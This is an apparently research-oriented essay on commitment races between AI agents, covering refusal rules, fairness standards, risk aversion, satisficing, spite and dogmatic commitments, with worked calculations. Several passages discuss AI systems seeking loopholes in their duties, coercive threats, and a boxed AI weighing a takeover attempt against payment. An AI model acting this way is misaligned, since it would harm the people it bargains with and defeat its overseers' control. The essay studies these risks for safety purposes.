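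Barrington meant the model for duties such as not killing, but it can also be applied to bargaining. Suppose B measures a breach by how far a demand exceeds 5, rounded to the nearest whole unit. A demand for 7 is a breach of 2, which B refuses whatever the consequences. A demand for 5.4 is a breach of zero, so B accepts the remaining 4.6, and anyone who knows the rounding will ask for just under 5.5. An exploiter could also break a large demand into many small ones. Barrington discusses a similar case, in which someone splits one certain killing into many small risks, and suggests rounding more finely as the risks add up. B would likewise have to keep a running total of what each counterpart had taken.

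Rounding makes such an agent break a standard axiom of decision theory. In Barrington's example, Ronnie must not kill but has no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the loaded chamber is in place, pulling the trigger kills Amber but saves many other people. Otherwise it only frightens her. A 1% risk of killing rounds to zero, so Ronnie should pull the trigger for the chance of saving the others. Yet he would have a duty not to pull it if he knew the chamber was loaded, and no reason to pull it if he knew the chamber was empty.

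Critics say that agents with such constraints can be led into outcomes they themselves consider worse, and that advanced systems will therefore learn to drop the constraints. Barrington replies that an agent with duties does not judge its acts by outcomes alone. Training that penalises the breach itself would not teach a system to abandon the duty either. In one possible design, a maximiser proposes actions and a separately trained vetoer blocks the forbidden ones until the maximiser learns to stop proposing them. Barrington grants that a system will have a motive to look for loopholes in its duties, so a rule against being exploited would have to withstand the agent's own planning as well as its opponents'. Such a rule does not stop the agent from making threats, but the design with a vetoer could also enforce a ban on them.

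### How many refusers would stop a race?

Refusal is most useful when it stops the other side from making the demand. In the base example, if nobody can tell agents that would refuse from agents that would give way, committing to 7 is no longer worthwhile once the share *r* that would refuse is above 2/7, about 29%. For a demand *d*, the threshold is 1 − 5/*d*, which is about 17% for a demand of 6 and 44% for a demand of 9. If the demander also loses 3 units in a clash, the threshold for a demand of 7 falls to 20%.

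A smaller share of refusers still makes the other agents commit less often. Suppose the others commit without seeing each other's choices, as in the mixed equilibrium described earlier, and refusers insist on 5. If *r* is the share of agents who refuse, each of the others commits with probability 2/5 − *r*/(1 − *r*). That is 40% with no refusers, 29% when a tenth of agents refuse, and 15% when a fifth do. The share of all bargains that end in a clash falls from 16% to 12% and then to 6%, even though refusers cause some of the remaining clashes.

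This improvement leaves the refusers worse off than the other agents. When refusers make up a tenth of the population, they expect 3.7 per bargain and everyone else about 4.5, because a refuser who meets a demand for 7 gets nothing, while an agent that waited gets 3. But if others can see who the refusers are, nobody commits to a demand against them, and they get 5 every time. The other agents still race among themselves and average 4.2.

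In the same discussion, Kokotajlo claimed that consequentialism is a "repulsor state, not an attractor state" for agents that understand commitment races, meaning that they would move away from it. Exploitative commitments look attractive to an agent that is confident of meeting consequentialists, but among agents with defences they waste resources, start fights and may provoke others to gang up on the bully. The figures above support his claim if refusers are visible, since an agent that changes from racing to refusing raises its average from 4.2 to 5. If refusers are hidden, an agent that weighs only consequences does better by leaving the refusing to others. Once refusers exceed 2/7 of the population, nobody demands 7 and both kinds get 5, so neither gains by switching. Evolutionary models are needed to determine whether refusers would spread from small numbers.

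Kokotajlo also argued that realistic agents would not start out as consequentialists unless someone built them that way, because evolution, culture or learning would already have given them some defences. Wei Dai was less reassured, noting that people often give in to threats and governments negotiate with terrorists, so AI systems that learn from people or defer to them may be no better. Future threats may also be unlike anything that shaped human instincts. Exploiters today have to keep their victims alive to work and avoid driving them to revolt, whereas a superintelligent exploiter could demand that its victims build an AI loyal to it and let that AI take over.

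Kokotajlo expected AI systems, by default, to handle threats much better than humans do. But he accepted that systems that defer to people would handle threats about as well as people do. He considered such systems one of the most likely routes to a really nasty conflict, along with people building naive consequentialists.

### If the other side refuses too

The deterrence calculation assumes that A considers B's likely response when choosing its demand. DiGiovanni, replying to Kokotajlo's proposal, doubted that a rule against exploitation could be made robust, because the problem arises from agents that may not consider that response. An exploiter that fears losing bargaining power by compromising may adopt its own nearly absolute rule against accepting an even split. Its early beliefs about whom it will meet may make this look like a good bet, and it may avoid revising them for fear of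 weakening its position. If B refuses such an agent's demand, B avoids being exploited, but the two still clash. DiGiovanni accepted that something might favour fair agents over exploitative ones, but doubted that the advantage was strong enough to solve the problem.

Kokotajlo replied that exploitation means the exploiter benefits. Nobody can exploit a rock, and nobody can use threats to exploit an agent that never gives in to them. Others may still hurt such an agent, and it may be very unhappy about that, but they haven't exploited it if they gain nothing. On this view, an agent can adopt the rule without assuming that its counterparts are consequentialists. But a consequentialist deciding whether to adopt it must consider how many of the agents it will meet have already committed to hurting anyone who refuses. If there are too many, the rule may do it more harm than good. An agent that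 values justice for its own sake would have a further reason to keep the rule.

The base example shows roughly how many already-committed bullies would make the rule a bad bet. Suppose B can adopt the rule openly. Against a bully that notices the rule before committing, B gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. Against a bully that has already committed to 7, B gets nothing instead of 3, a loss of 3. The rule therefore benefits B on average if bullies of the first kind outnumber those of the second by more than 3 to 2. If bullies that have already committed also inflict a loss of 20 on anyone who refuses them, the first kind must outnumber them by more than 11.5 to 1. A rule that works well against bullies that can do little harm could therefore be a bad bet against one that can do great harm and may have already committed.

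DiGiovanni accepted the point about the word "exploited" and said that "you won't get exploited if you decide not to concede" is almost trivially true, but that the hard part is refusing robustly. He added that an agent that carries out a pointless threat need not be stupid, since it may have committed to the threat earlier, when it expected to gain from the commitment. He thought such commitments would probably be rare, because an agent would need rather extreme values and little to lose, but he was unsure what misaligned AI systems might want.

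By the end, Kokotajlo and DiGiovanni held similar views. Kokotajlo agreed that agents have the same incentive to commit early whether they want to exploit others or to protect themselves. He suspected that several things favour fairness over brinkmanship, but was far from confident that together they solve the problem. Both would leave the choice of bargaining strategy to later, wiser AI systems. DiGiovanni would first put failsafes in place, such as safe Pareto improvements, which change how agents bargain without leaving any of them worse off. Kokotajlo hoped that agents could put off thinking in detail about what their adversaries might commit to until after finding a good strategy.

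### Two honest standards of fairness

A rule against exploitation needs a standard for what counts as a fair share, and two agents that both want to be fair can still choose different standards. *The Commitment Races problem* describes an imagined war between AI systems that broke out because they used different bargaining solutions, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky.

If B in the earlier example can use up to 6 of the 10 units instead of 5, the Nash solution still gives each agent 5, because no other division has a product of gains as large as 5 × 5 = 25. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution now gives A 6.25, which is 5/8 of its maximum of 10, and B 3.75, which is 5/8 of its maximum of 6. If A insists on 6.25 and B on 5, they clash because their claims total 11.25, more than the 10 units available.

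Neither has made a mathematical error. The Nash solution is the only one that satisfies four conditions, including that removing options the parties would not have chosen must not change the result. B's limit rules out only divisions that give B more than 6, so the Nash solution is still the even split. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution drops this condition and makes each agent's share depend on the most it could have received, so that an agent never loses when its possibilities expand. A and B could each understand both proofs and still disagree about which conditions a fair settlement should meet. Gauthier's constrained maximisers have the same problem. He chose a rule that amounts to Kalai–Smorodinsky in standard bargaining problems, but Carlsmith notes that Gauthier's definition does not tell agents which fair and beneficial plan to follow, and that agents with incompatible plans could end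 in disaster.

With rigid refusal, agents lose as much from a tiny disagreement as from a large one. If B could use 9 instead of 6, A's Kalai–Smorodinsky share would be about 5.26. The two claims would overlap by only 0.26, but the agents would still lose all 10.

In 2021, Stastny and colleagues studied this problem in learning systems, where they called it normative disagreement. They argued, and showed in experiments, that learning methods designed to produce cooperation can fail when there are several cooperative outcomes and the agents prefer different ones. Agents that could switch between norms cooperated significantly more, but some failures remained because an agent that adapts more readily to other agents' norms is also easier to exploit.

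### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

An agent can take a middle course between giving in and refusing outright. Yudkowsky, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, suggested accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. In his example, two programs that can read each other's code play four rounds of a game in which each must cooperate or defect. Each gets 12 in total if both always cooperate, and 8 if both always defect. Suppose the opponent will agree only to a deal that gives it 14 and leaves the agent 9. Yudkowsky thinks the agent should refuse, although 9 is more than 8, because otherwise everyone who can read its code will offer it only that deal.

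Suppose the opponent sincerely believes that the fair result is 13 for itself and 11 for the agent. The agent should not accept that either, but it can safely accept a deal that gives the opponent 11 and itself 10. The opponent then gets less than the 12 it would have had from full cooperation, so it gains nothing by skewing its idea of fairness. The opponent can likewise accept, because the agent gets less than the 11 the opponent thought fair. Each side could prepare a list of such deals, each more unfair to itself and worse for the other than the last, and the two could agree on a deal that is on both lists. *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes the idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

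When the agents cannot shrink the sum, refusing at random, as Yudkowsky proposed for the ultimatum game, has a similar effect. In the base example, accepting a demand for 7 just under 5/7 of the time wastes about 2.9 of the 10 units on average. That is a large loss for a single bargain, but always refusing would waste all 10.

The same method reduces the conflict between the two fairness standards. The table shows several rules applied to the case where A thinks it is owed 6.25 and B thinks it is owed 5. It leaves out the small margins that make an unfair demand strictly unprofitable.

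| What happens | A expects | B expects | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both insist on their claims | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A demands 6.25 and B accepts 80% of the time | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| B demands 5 and A accepts 75% of the time | 3.75 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| Each gets what the other thinks it is owed | 5 | 3.75 | 1.25 |

The last row follows a suggestion from a reply to Yudkowsky's post. It wastes the least, but each agent's standard determines only what the other gets. An agent could therefore tighten its standard out of spite, or threaten to, without losing anything itself. Yudkowsky's lists avoid this because both sides lose something with each further step.

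All these rules require an agent to know how much the other side really gains. Yudkowsky warned that offering someone a smaller trade at a less fair price doesn't penalize them if they can get the same offer again elsewhere. In an online discussion of random refusal, Shlomi pointed out that bargaining methods designed to capture all the available gains are vulnerable to agents that lie about their preferences.

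Accepting some unfair offers also weakens deterrence when bullies cannot tell agents apart. Suppose some agents follow the 5/7 rule and the rest always give way. A demand for 7 earns almost 5 from the first group and 7 from the second, so it beats negotiating unless nearly everyone follows the rule. If the first group always refused instead, it would need to make up only 29% of the population to make the demand unprofitable. If half the population resists, the resisters would have to accept a demand for 7 less than 3/7 of the time to make it unprofitable. They would then also reject more than half of the demands from agents that sincerely believed they were owed 7.

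## Are agents with several values, or that settle for enough, less prone to race?

A rule against being exploited governs how an agent responds to demands, but whether it makes demands of its own depends more on what it values. In the base example, an agent that commits gains 2 if the other side waits (7 instead of 5) and loses 3 if the other side has also committed (0 instead of 3). An agent's values can make it less prone to commit if they make the gain matter less to it or the loss matter more. Most people who have written about such values were addressing other problems, so the links to commitment races are inferences except where a source makes them. The calculations are again illustrative.

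### The shape of utility

The agents so far have valued every unit equally, which makes them neutral about risk. An agent that values each further unit less than the last is risk-averse, so it prefers a certain 5 to an even chance of 10 or nothing. An agent that values each further unit more is risk-seeking. If *u*(*x*) is the value of *x* units and *u*(0) is zero, each agent in the mixed equilibrium commits with probability

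*p* = [*u*(7) − *u*(5)] / [*u*(7) − *u*(5) + *u*(3)].

With square-root utility, going from 5 to 7 units adds 0.41 and going from 0 to 3 adds 1.73, so *p* is 0.41/2.14, or 19%. With squared utility, the same steps add 24 and 9, so *p* is 24/33, or 73%.

| Value of *x* units | Each agent commits | They clash | Each expects, in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*x* | 19% | 4% | 4.8 |
| *x* | 40% | 16% | 4.2 |
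| *x*² | 73% | 53% | 2.4 |

All three agents are consequentialists in Kokotajlo's narrow sense, and all are maximisers. They differ only in how much they value a seventh unit compared with a third, but that difference changes the clash rate from 4% to 53%.

The commitment rates are also break-even points outside equilibrium. A square-root agent commits only if it thinks the other side has less than a 19% chance of committing. In an earlier example, two risk-neutral agents each put that chance at 30%, so both committed and got nothing. Two square-root agents with the same beliefs would wait and get 5 each.

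However, a cautious agent tends to get a smaller share against a bolder one. If each side puts the chance at 30%, a risk-neutral agent commits, a square-root agent waits, and they split the sum 7 to 3. Peaceful bargaining can be almost as lopsided, since the Nash solution gives the square-root agent only about 3.3 of the 10. People who build an agent to bargain for them therefore have a reason to make it less cautious than they are.

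Risk aversion also makes an agent easier to bluff. Suppose A demands 7 out of 10. B thinks that if it refuses, A might carry out a threat that leaves B with nothing, and that otherwise they will split the 10 evenly. A risk-neutral B gives in if it puts the chance that A will follow through above 40%, but a B whose utility is the square root of its share gives in above about 23%. In Kokotajlo's terms, risk aversion makes an agent less of a bully and more of a coward.

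Risk-seeking agents, by contrast, may prefer a gamble to a guaranteed share. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines an agent that values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. It would prefer an even chance of all the matter in its future to a guaranteed half, because the gamble is worth twice as much on average. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare but warrant caution.

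Two agents with squared utility could still agree to toss a coin for the whole 10, since both would prefer that, worth 50 on average, to taking 5 each, worth 25. If they could bind the loser to honour the toss, neither would want to demand 7 instead, which is worth only 49. But a demand for 8 is worth 64, and would restart the race.

### What research on risk and conflict adds

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to acquire resources. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that this is less threatening when a system is unsure of winning a conflict, because it has less reason to fight when its chances are lower. Its choice depends on how much it expects to get from cooperating compared with fighting, given that it could win or lose. He suggested building systems whose demands people could satisfy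 with few resources, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what a system would get from cooperating and what it would get from winning.

Shulman, in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, claims that very different goals lead to risk aversion over resources, with a narrow class of exceptions. A risk-averse system would accept a credible offer of cooperation unless it was very confident of winning. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on their joint work, Salamon imagines a boxed AI that can either cooperate for a reward or try to take over the universe, with an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of being caught and shut down.

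Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) calculates how little money could persuade a risk-averse AI not to attempt a takeover. A risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over would want more than half the universe in exchange for staying peaceful. An AI that values wealth of *w* dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01*w*) would settle for a 51% chance of about $394, because no amount of wealth can be worth more than 1 to it. By the same function, it would prefer a certain payment of about $161 to Salamon's 80% chance of the universe.

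These proposals concern an AI deciding whether to rebel against people who have offered it a deal. Clifton's argument is more closely related to commitment races. He includes risk-seeking among the preferences that narrow the range of outcomes agents prefer over conflict. He argues that such preferences make miscoordination more dangerous, including miscoordination caused by incompatible commitments.

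The comparison with rebellion has limits, because a risk-averse agent favours whichever option is safer. In the base example, waiting is safer because it guarantees at least 3. Waiting is less attractive when latecomers get very little. If the available demand is 9 instead of 7, square-root agents commit 43% of the time and clash 19% of the time, which is more often than risk-neutral agents clash when the demand is 7. When the demand is 9, risk-neutral agents clash 64% of the time.

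An agent with a square-root utility function also becomes less cautious as it gets richer. One that already owns 10 units commits 36% of the time, and one that owns 1,000 commits almost as often as a risk-neutral agent. A system that pooled the winnings of a million copies would behave much like the richer agent. Forethought recommends its exponential function, known as constant absolute risk aversion, partly because an agent with that function makes the same choices however rich it is. Copies of such an agent also have no reason to agree to act as if they were risk-neutral.

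With this function, the size of the bargain matters instead. When bargaining over $10, two of Forethought's example agents would each commit 39% of the time, about as often as risk-neutral agents. That falls to 30% over $100 and 0.6% over $1,000. So an agent that races over small sums may hold back when a clash would be expensive.

Present systems seem only mildly cautious. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much models discount gambles, meaning how far below the average payout they value them. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 discounted the smallest gambles by about 5% and those worth $10 million by roughly 15%. GPT 5.6 Sol's discount rose from zero to about 8%, while two smaller open-weight models stayed close to zero at every size. For comparison, an agent that starts with nothing and whose utility is the square root of its wealth discounts an even chance of 10 or nothing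 by 50%, although discounts vary with the gamble.

Training can increase this caution. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described a risk-averse character in first-person statements, then trained each of four models to behave as it did when those statements were in its prompt. The two Gemma models roughly matched their prompted versions on standard gambles, but the two Qwen models improved much less. When the question format changed, the best Qwen models trained this way did better than models trained on the original format, while the larger Gemma model became too cautious to take bets that were only slightly favourable. All four models also became more inclined towards immediate rewards. If that carried over to bargaining, an agent might care less about its reputation and so have less reason to resist threats.

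### Settling for enough

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for a search that stops at the first option that is good enough. Shulman's systems with demands that take few resources to satisfy would be similar. The effect on a race depends on how much is enough. Suppose an agent cares only about getting at least a certain amount and chooses whichever option is more likely to deliver it.

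| The agent needs | Waiting delivers it | Committing to 7 delivers it | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | always | if the other side waits | wait |
| 5 | if the other side waits | if the other side waits | either |
| 6 | never | if the other side waits | commit |

Two agents content with a payoff of 3 never race, and each ends up with 5. Two agents content with 5 are indifferent between committing and waiting, so the outcome depends on how they break ties. If each tosses a coin, they clash 25% of the time, more often than risk-neutral maximisers. If they wait whenever they are indifferent, they never clash. Two agents that each need 6 both commit, so they always clash.

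Clifton describes an extreme version, an "unforgiving" agent that would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Two such agents that prefer different settlements behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit. An agent that counts 5.9 as no better than nothing is similar to an unforgiving agent.

Settling for enough therefore prevents clashes only when both agents can have enough at once. If two agents are dividing 10, and one needs 6 and the other 3, the first commits to 7 and the second takes the remaining 3. If the second needs 4 instead, both needs still fit within 10, but a demand for 7 leaves the second agent short. The first would have to demand exactly 6, which requires knowing what the other needs.

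An agent with modest needs can still have a reason to hurry. If other agents might demand 9 out of 10, an agent content with 3 can't rely on getting it by waiting, so it may want to commit first. Its commitment would do little harm, though, since a demand for 3 is compatible with any demand up to 7.

Simon's rule is also looser than the one in the table, since it does not specify which acceptable option an agent should pick. If an agent accepts any option that gives it at least 3 on average, committing is acceptable as long as the other side commits less than 4/7 of the time. An agent that happened to consider committing before its other options would then commit and have no reason to look for something safer.

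Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limit how far an agent departs from ordinary behaviour. A quantilizer takes the actions that some trusted source, such as a person, might choose, weights each by how often the source would choose it, and picks at random from the best tenth, say. It therefore takes no action more than ten times as often as the source would. If people in A's position would bind themselves to 7 only 1% of the time, the quantilizer does so at most 10% of the time, and two independent quantilizers clash at most 1% of the time. But if people would do it 5% of the time, the limits rise to 50% and 25%, so a quantilizer modelled on people who commit easily could race more than a risk-neutral maximiser.

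The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and his collaborators have proposed aspiration-based designs, in which an agent aims for an expected result within a given range instead of the highest one possible. Unlike a minimum, an upper limit can rule out committing because the expected result is too high. Suppose A aims for an expected result between 4 and 5. If A thinks B has a 10% chance of committing, committing would give A 6.3 on average, which is too much, while waiting would give it 4.8. A therefore waits when B is unlikely to commit, which is when a maximiser would be most tempted to commit. Committing is acceptable to A only if A puts B's chance of committing between about 29% and 43%, and waiting is acceptable there too. A designer could make A wait in those cases by adding a preference for the less drastic of two acceptable actions. The design would not help if both agents aimed for at least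 6, because they could not both succeed.

### Several things to bargain over

An agent that wants many things can still be an ordinary maximiser, as long as it trades them off at fixed rates. For example, an agent that values a litre of water as much as two litres of oil can rank every mixture of the two on a single scale. An agent with pluralistic values has no fixed rate of exchange between at least some of them. Both kinds of agent can gain from negotiating over several issues at once.

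Tomasik gives the example of deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce suffering in the wild. Each side has an even chance of winning control of the future, and winning is worth 100 to it, so fighting is worth 50 on average. But the ecologists may care most about large animals and the variety of species. The welfarists could then eliminate much of the insect suffering and keep some of everything else. If this compromise is worth 60 to each side, both prefer it to fighting.

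It is less clear that such trades discourage early commitment. Suppose A values one good at 7 and another at 3, and B values them the other way round. Each gets 5 if they split both goods evenly, and 7 if each takes its favourite. A could instead commit to taking all of its favourite and 4/7 of the other, which would leave B with 3, as in the base example. If both can make such demands, each commits 36% of the time and they clash 13% of the time, slightly less than before.

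Now suppose each agent's demand would gain it an extra 2, as in the base example. To get this, an agent has to take two-thirds of the good that the other values most, which leaves the other with only 2.3. Each agent therefore has less to lose by committing, so each commits 46% of the time, and they clash 21% of the time. They still average more than in the base example (4.8 instead of 4.2) because there is more to share. Trade across issues makes agreement more valuable, but it also increases what an agent can gain from an early demand.

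Having several concerns has a second benefit when an agent can satisfy them one at a time. Tomasik points out that both of his factions could deal with their most important concerns first, so further control would matter less and less to them. Their returns would diminish, as they do with square-root utility. Suppose an agent has five concerns that each take 2 units to satisfy and are worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 when satisfied. In the base example, two such agents would commit 26% of the time and clash 7% of the time. An agent with a single goal would behave the same way if its returns diminished as quickly, so the protection does not depend on having several values.

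Compromise also requires the two sides to agree roughly on what would happen without it. Tomasik suggests that the terms should reflect each side's chance of winning, and that disagreement about those chances may be one reason people and animals still fight. If the ecologists and the welfarists each thought they had a 70% chance of winning, each would reject a compromise worth 60. Tomasik also notes that offering people money for a sacred value can make them less willing to compromise, although they may accept another sacred value in exchange.

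### Compromise within one agent

An agent with several values also needs a rule for when they conflict. Suppose one value is risk-averse, like the square-root agent's, and another is risk-neutral. If the agent commits only when committing is better by both values, it must put the chance of a rival commitment below 19%. If being better by either value is enough, the limit is 40%. Having several values therefore makes an agent more cautious only if its risk-averse values are enough to rule out a commitment.

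A veto has the opposite effect once somebody makes an offer. Schelling's negotiators gained strength from a statute that the legislature could not change in time. Likewise, an agent that can accept a deal only if it is acceptable under every one of the agent's values might truthfully tell its counterpart that it cannot settle for less than 6. Two agents with such vetoes could clash even though neither decided to race.

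### Respect for the other side

In the base example, agents commit and clash less often the more they value what the other side gets. If each values the other's units at a quarter of its own, each commits 24% of the time and they clash 6% of the time. If they value them at half, the figures fall to 13% and 2%. But such agents are easy to exploit. For example, an agent that values the other's units at half its own would give up all 10 units to avoid a clash, because it values the other side's 10 at 5 and a clash at nothing.

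An agent that respects others' autonomy might dislike forcing them into a deal without caring how much they end up with. If it counts committing as a loss of 1 unit, it commits 20% of the time. If it counts the loss as 2 or more, it has nothing to gain from committing. This dislike doesn't change how it responds to threats, but if it also resents violations of its own autonomy, it may refuse to give in, like the earlier agent that counted extorted deals as worth less. A society of agents with both attitudes would start fewer races but might fight harder against an outsider who started one.

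### Preferences with gaps

An agent has incomplete preferences if it sometimes neither prefers one of two options nor considers them equally good. Usually, slightly improving one of the options does not make the agent prefer it. Suppose B values both resources and independence, but has no rate of exchange between them. If B gives in to A's threat and accepts 3, it gains resources but loses independence, so it may have no preference between accepting and refusing. Raising the offer to 3.5 need not change that.

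This could discourage bullies, who could no longer count on B to accept the option with the higher payoff. It could also make peace harder to reach, because A might offer a real concession that B still doesn't prefer. If B refuses by default when it has no preference, it clashes with anyone already committed to 7. If it accepts by default, it is as easy to exploit as Kokotajlo's consequentialist.

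A similar gap can affect B's decision to commit. Suppose B judges its options by both square-root and squared utility, and prefers one option to another only when it is better by both measures. B then prefers to commit if it puts A's chance of committing below 19%, and to wait if it puts that chance above 73%. In between, it has no preference. If B puts the chance at 30%, it would prefer to wait only if the peaceful share rose from 5 to more than 6.7, and A and B could not both get that much out of 10.

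A familiar objection to incomplete preferences is that they can lead an agent to a sure loss. The agent might swap one option for another that it cannot compare with the first, and then swap that for a slightly worse version of the first. It can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. But it must then remember how its present options came about, unlike Kokotajlo's consequentialist. Forethought's risk-averse agents do not have this problem because their preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, including completeness.

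### Would virtues make a difference?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals give agents similar reasons to acquire power and resources. The post *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue-driven AIs?* accepts some version of this idea for agents that do whatever they expect to bring about a desired outcome, but asks whether it also holds for agents motivated by virtues such as honesty or loyalty. An early commitment is a source of power over others, so the question applies to commitment races too.

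The answer probably depends on the virtue. A patient or generous agent might not want to demand 7. An agent with a strong sense of honour might bind itself sooner than a maximiser would, and then refuse to back down from a demand that no longer served any purpose.

It is also uncertain whether virtue-driven agents differ in kind from maximisers. A maximiser follows a general procedure, but it is hard to state an equally general one for being loyal. A programmer could list what a loyal agent does in each situation, but the list would not cover new situations. If the agent instead works out which action would best express loyalty, it may be maximising loyalty. Defenders of virtue ethics can reply that practical wisdom has always included foresight, and that an agent can predict consequences without treating any outcome as its final aim. For example, a loyal friend may foresee that a lie would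 preserve the friendship and still tell the truth.

One can often describe such a friend as a consequentialist, but a counterpart could not predict from that description whether the friend will commit first or give in to a threat. An agent that aims to act honestly might keep its own promises whatever the consequences, while one that aims for as much honesty as possible in the world might break a promise to prevent two lies. People could call both agents virtuous, but in the base example the first might stand by a rash demand for 7 and the second might abandon it.

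## What makes a commitment dogmatic, and what does it do to bargaining?

A commitment is dogmatic if an agent keeps it whatever the other side does and whatever the agent learns. Most human commitments are looser. Schelling's house buyer would forfeit $5,000 if he paid more than $16,000, but he could still do so for a good enough reason. If he found out that the house was worth $30,000 to him, he could pay $20,000 for it, forfeit the $5,000 and still come out $5,000 ahead. A dogmatic buyer would still refuse to pay more than $16,000 and would lose the house.

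### Where an unbending demand comes from

An agent may bind itself for a good reason and remain bound after that reason no longer holds. Suppose A thinks B has a 30% chance of committing, so A binds itself to demanding 7. A then learns that B has also bound itself to demanding 7. A now knows that its demand will get it nothing, but it cannot take the demand back. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that end up in this position after rewriting themselves to punish bullies.

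Other agents never chose their demands. A firm might train a purchasing agent never to pay above a certain price, and the agent might keep refusing after the market price had doubled. Such a rule can also arise without anyone intending it. Clifton notes that if developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, those agents have a reason to give up some of their own score to lower an opponent's, much as evolution can select for spite. In the base example, an agent scored on the difference between the two payoffs gets −4 for taking 3 while the other side takes 7, and 0 for a clash, so training on that score would teach it to refuse the 3.

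An AI system could also learn stubbornness from human data. Negotiators often assume that whatever helps the other side must hurt their side, and they tend to see their own claims as the fair ones. Clifton worries that a system might mistake the first bias for spite, or copy biases that people would not endorse if they noticed them.

An agent may also refuse to compromise because of what it values. Clifton's unforgiving agent would rather punish than compromise, so it would refuse even if no past commitment bound it.

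We can tell these agents apart by imagining that, after a clash, both sides are offered a chance to withdraw their demands without penalty. Agents that bound themselves for advantage would accept, because both would rather negotiate. Unforgiving agents would decline. For an agent with an inherited rule, the answer depends on whether the rule covers the offer, and its designers might accept on its behalf.

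The remedies also differ. For incompatible commitments, Clifton suggests building systems that reason more cautiously about binding themselves, and writing instructions for human overseers on which kinds of reasoning about commitment to encourage. These measures would do little for an unforgiving agent, because it never decided to commit. For unforgiving preferences, he suggests finding and removing the training environments that reward them, and developing tests that reveal them.

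### What happens when a dogmatist meets someone

Suppose A demands 7 in every bargain, no matter who the other side is. Economists call such a bargainer an obstinate type. The illustrative figures below show how much the outcome depends on B, the other bargainer.

| How B behaves | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| Knows A's demand and takes what is left | 7 | 3 |
| Does not know it, and commits to 7 with probability 2/5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
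| Accepts a demand for 7 just under 5/7 of the time | just under 5 | about 2.1 |
| Always demands 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Always demands 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always demands 7 | 0 | 0 |

Without any planning, A does very well against an informed agent that yields, such as Kokotajlo's consequentialist. B cannot persuade or scare A into dropping its demand. But two dogmatists whose demands add up to more than 10 always clash, whereas two agents that race in the mixed equilibrium clash 16% of the time.

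Better information does not help them. Two dogmatists could read each other's code, know that their demands were incompatible, and still get nothing.

These clashes can happen without a race. Suppose designers give every agent a fixed whole-number demand from 1 to 9, each equally likely, without considering bargaining advantage. In 36 of the 81 possible pairings the demands exceed 10, so 44% of bargains fail. Or suppose two-fifths of all agents always demand 7 and the rest yield to them. If agents meet at random, 16% of meetings end in a clash, the same rate as in the mixed equilibrium. Someone who saw only the results could not tell whether these agents had raced to commit or had never considered committing.

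Giving agents fixed rules or fixed values instead of making them consequentialists may cause the same damage as a commitment race, even if the agents never race to commit. The risk depends on how much the rules demand, since an agent that insists on at least 3 can accept far more settlements than one that insists on at least 7.

### Spite and other conflict-prone preferences

Clifton uses the term "conflict-prone preferences" for a spectrum with unforgivingness and pure spite at its far end. A purely spiteful agent acts as though its only aim were to make another agent do badly. He thinks it quite unlikely that an agent would see no downside at all to conflict. Milder forms matter because, like risk-seeking, they leave fewer settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

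In the base example, suppose each agent counts every unit the other gets as a loss of half a unit. Getting 3 while the other gets 7 is then worth 3 − 3.5, or −0.5, which is worse than a clash. Each agent needs more than 3.3 of the 10 units to prefer a division to a clash. If each counts the other's gains as a full loss, no division is better than a clash for both of them.

Spite also makes agents more willing to race. If each agent counts each unit the other gets as a loss of a quarter of a unit, each commits 67% of the time in the mixed equilibrium and they clash 44% of the time, compared with 40% and 16% when neither is spiteful. If that loss is more than three-sevenths of a unit, giving way is worse than a clash, so both always commit. These agents are still consequentialists in Kokotajlo's sense, so an agent can be immovable without rules or principles.

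Clifton counts a conflict as inefficient only if all the agents involved would have preferred some other outcome. A fight between two unforgiving agents is therefore not inefficient, because there is no outcome they would both have preferred. He applies the same reasoning to one of Fearon's explanations for war, in which two factions fight over a holy site and no payment could make up for losing it. If the factions really value the site this way, the war is not inefficient for them, however terrible it is for everyone else. Better methods of negotiation would not help, because they are ways to find a deal that both sides prefer to fighting, and no such deal exists.

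People seem to value punishment for its own sake to some extent. In ultimatum game experiments, they typically turn down unfair splits even though refusing costs them money. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?*, a study of young Israeli Jews, concluded that their support for violence had more to do with justice and meaning than with any expected improvement in their circumstances. The study covered one age group in one long conflict, and it calls for research on whether the finding holds elsewhere.

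### Sacred values

A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for anything else. Althaus and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, argue that such values are a defining feature of fanatics and make peaceful bargaining extremely difficult. They define fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, hatred of an enemy group and willingness to use any means. They argue that it worsens four of the five standard causes of war they review. Their evidence concerns people and states, so any conclusion drawn from it about AI bargaining is an extrapolation. They also say in a footnote that it is unclear how fanaticism interacts with commitment races.

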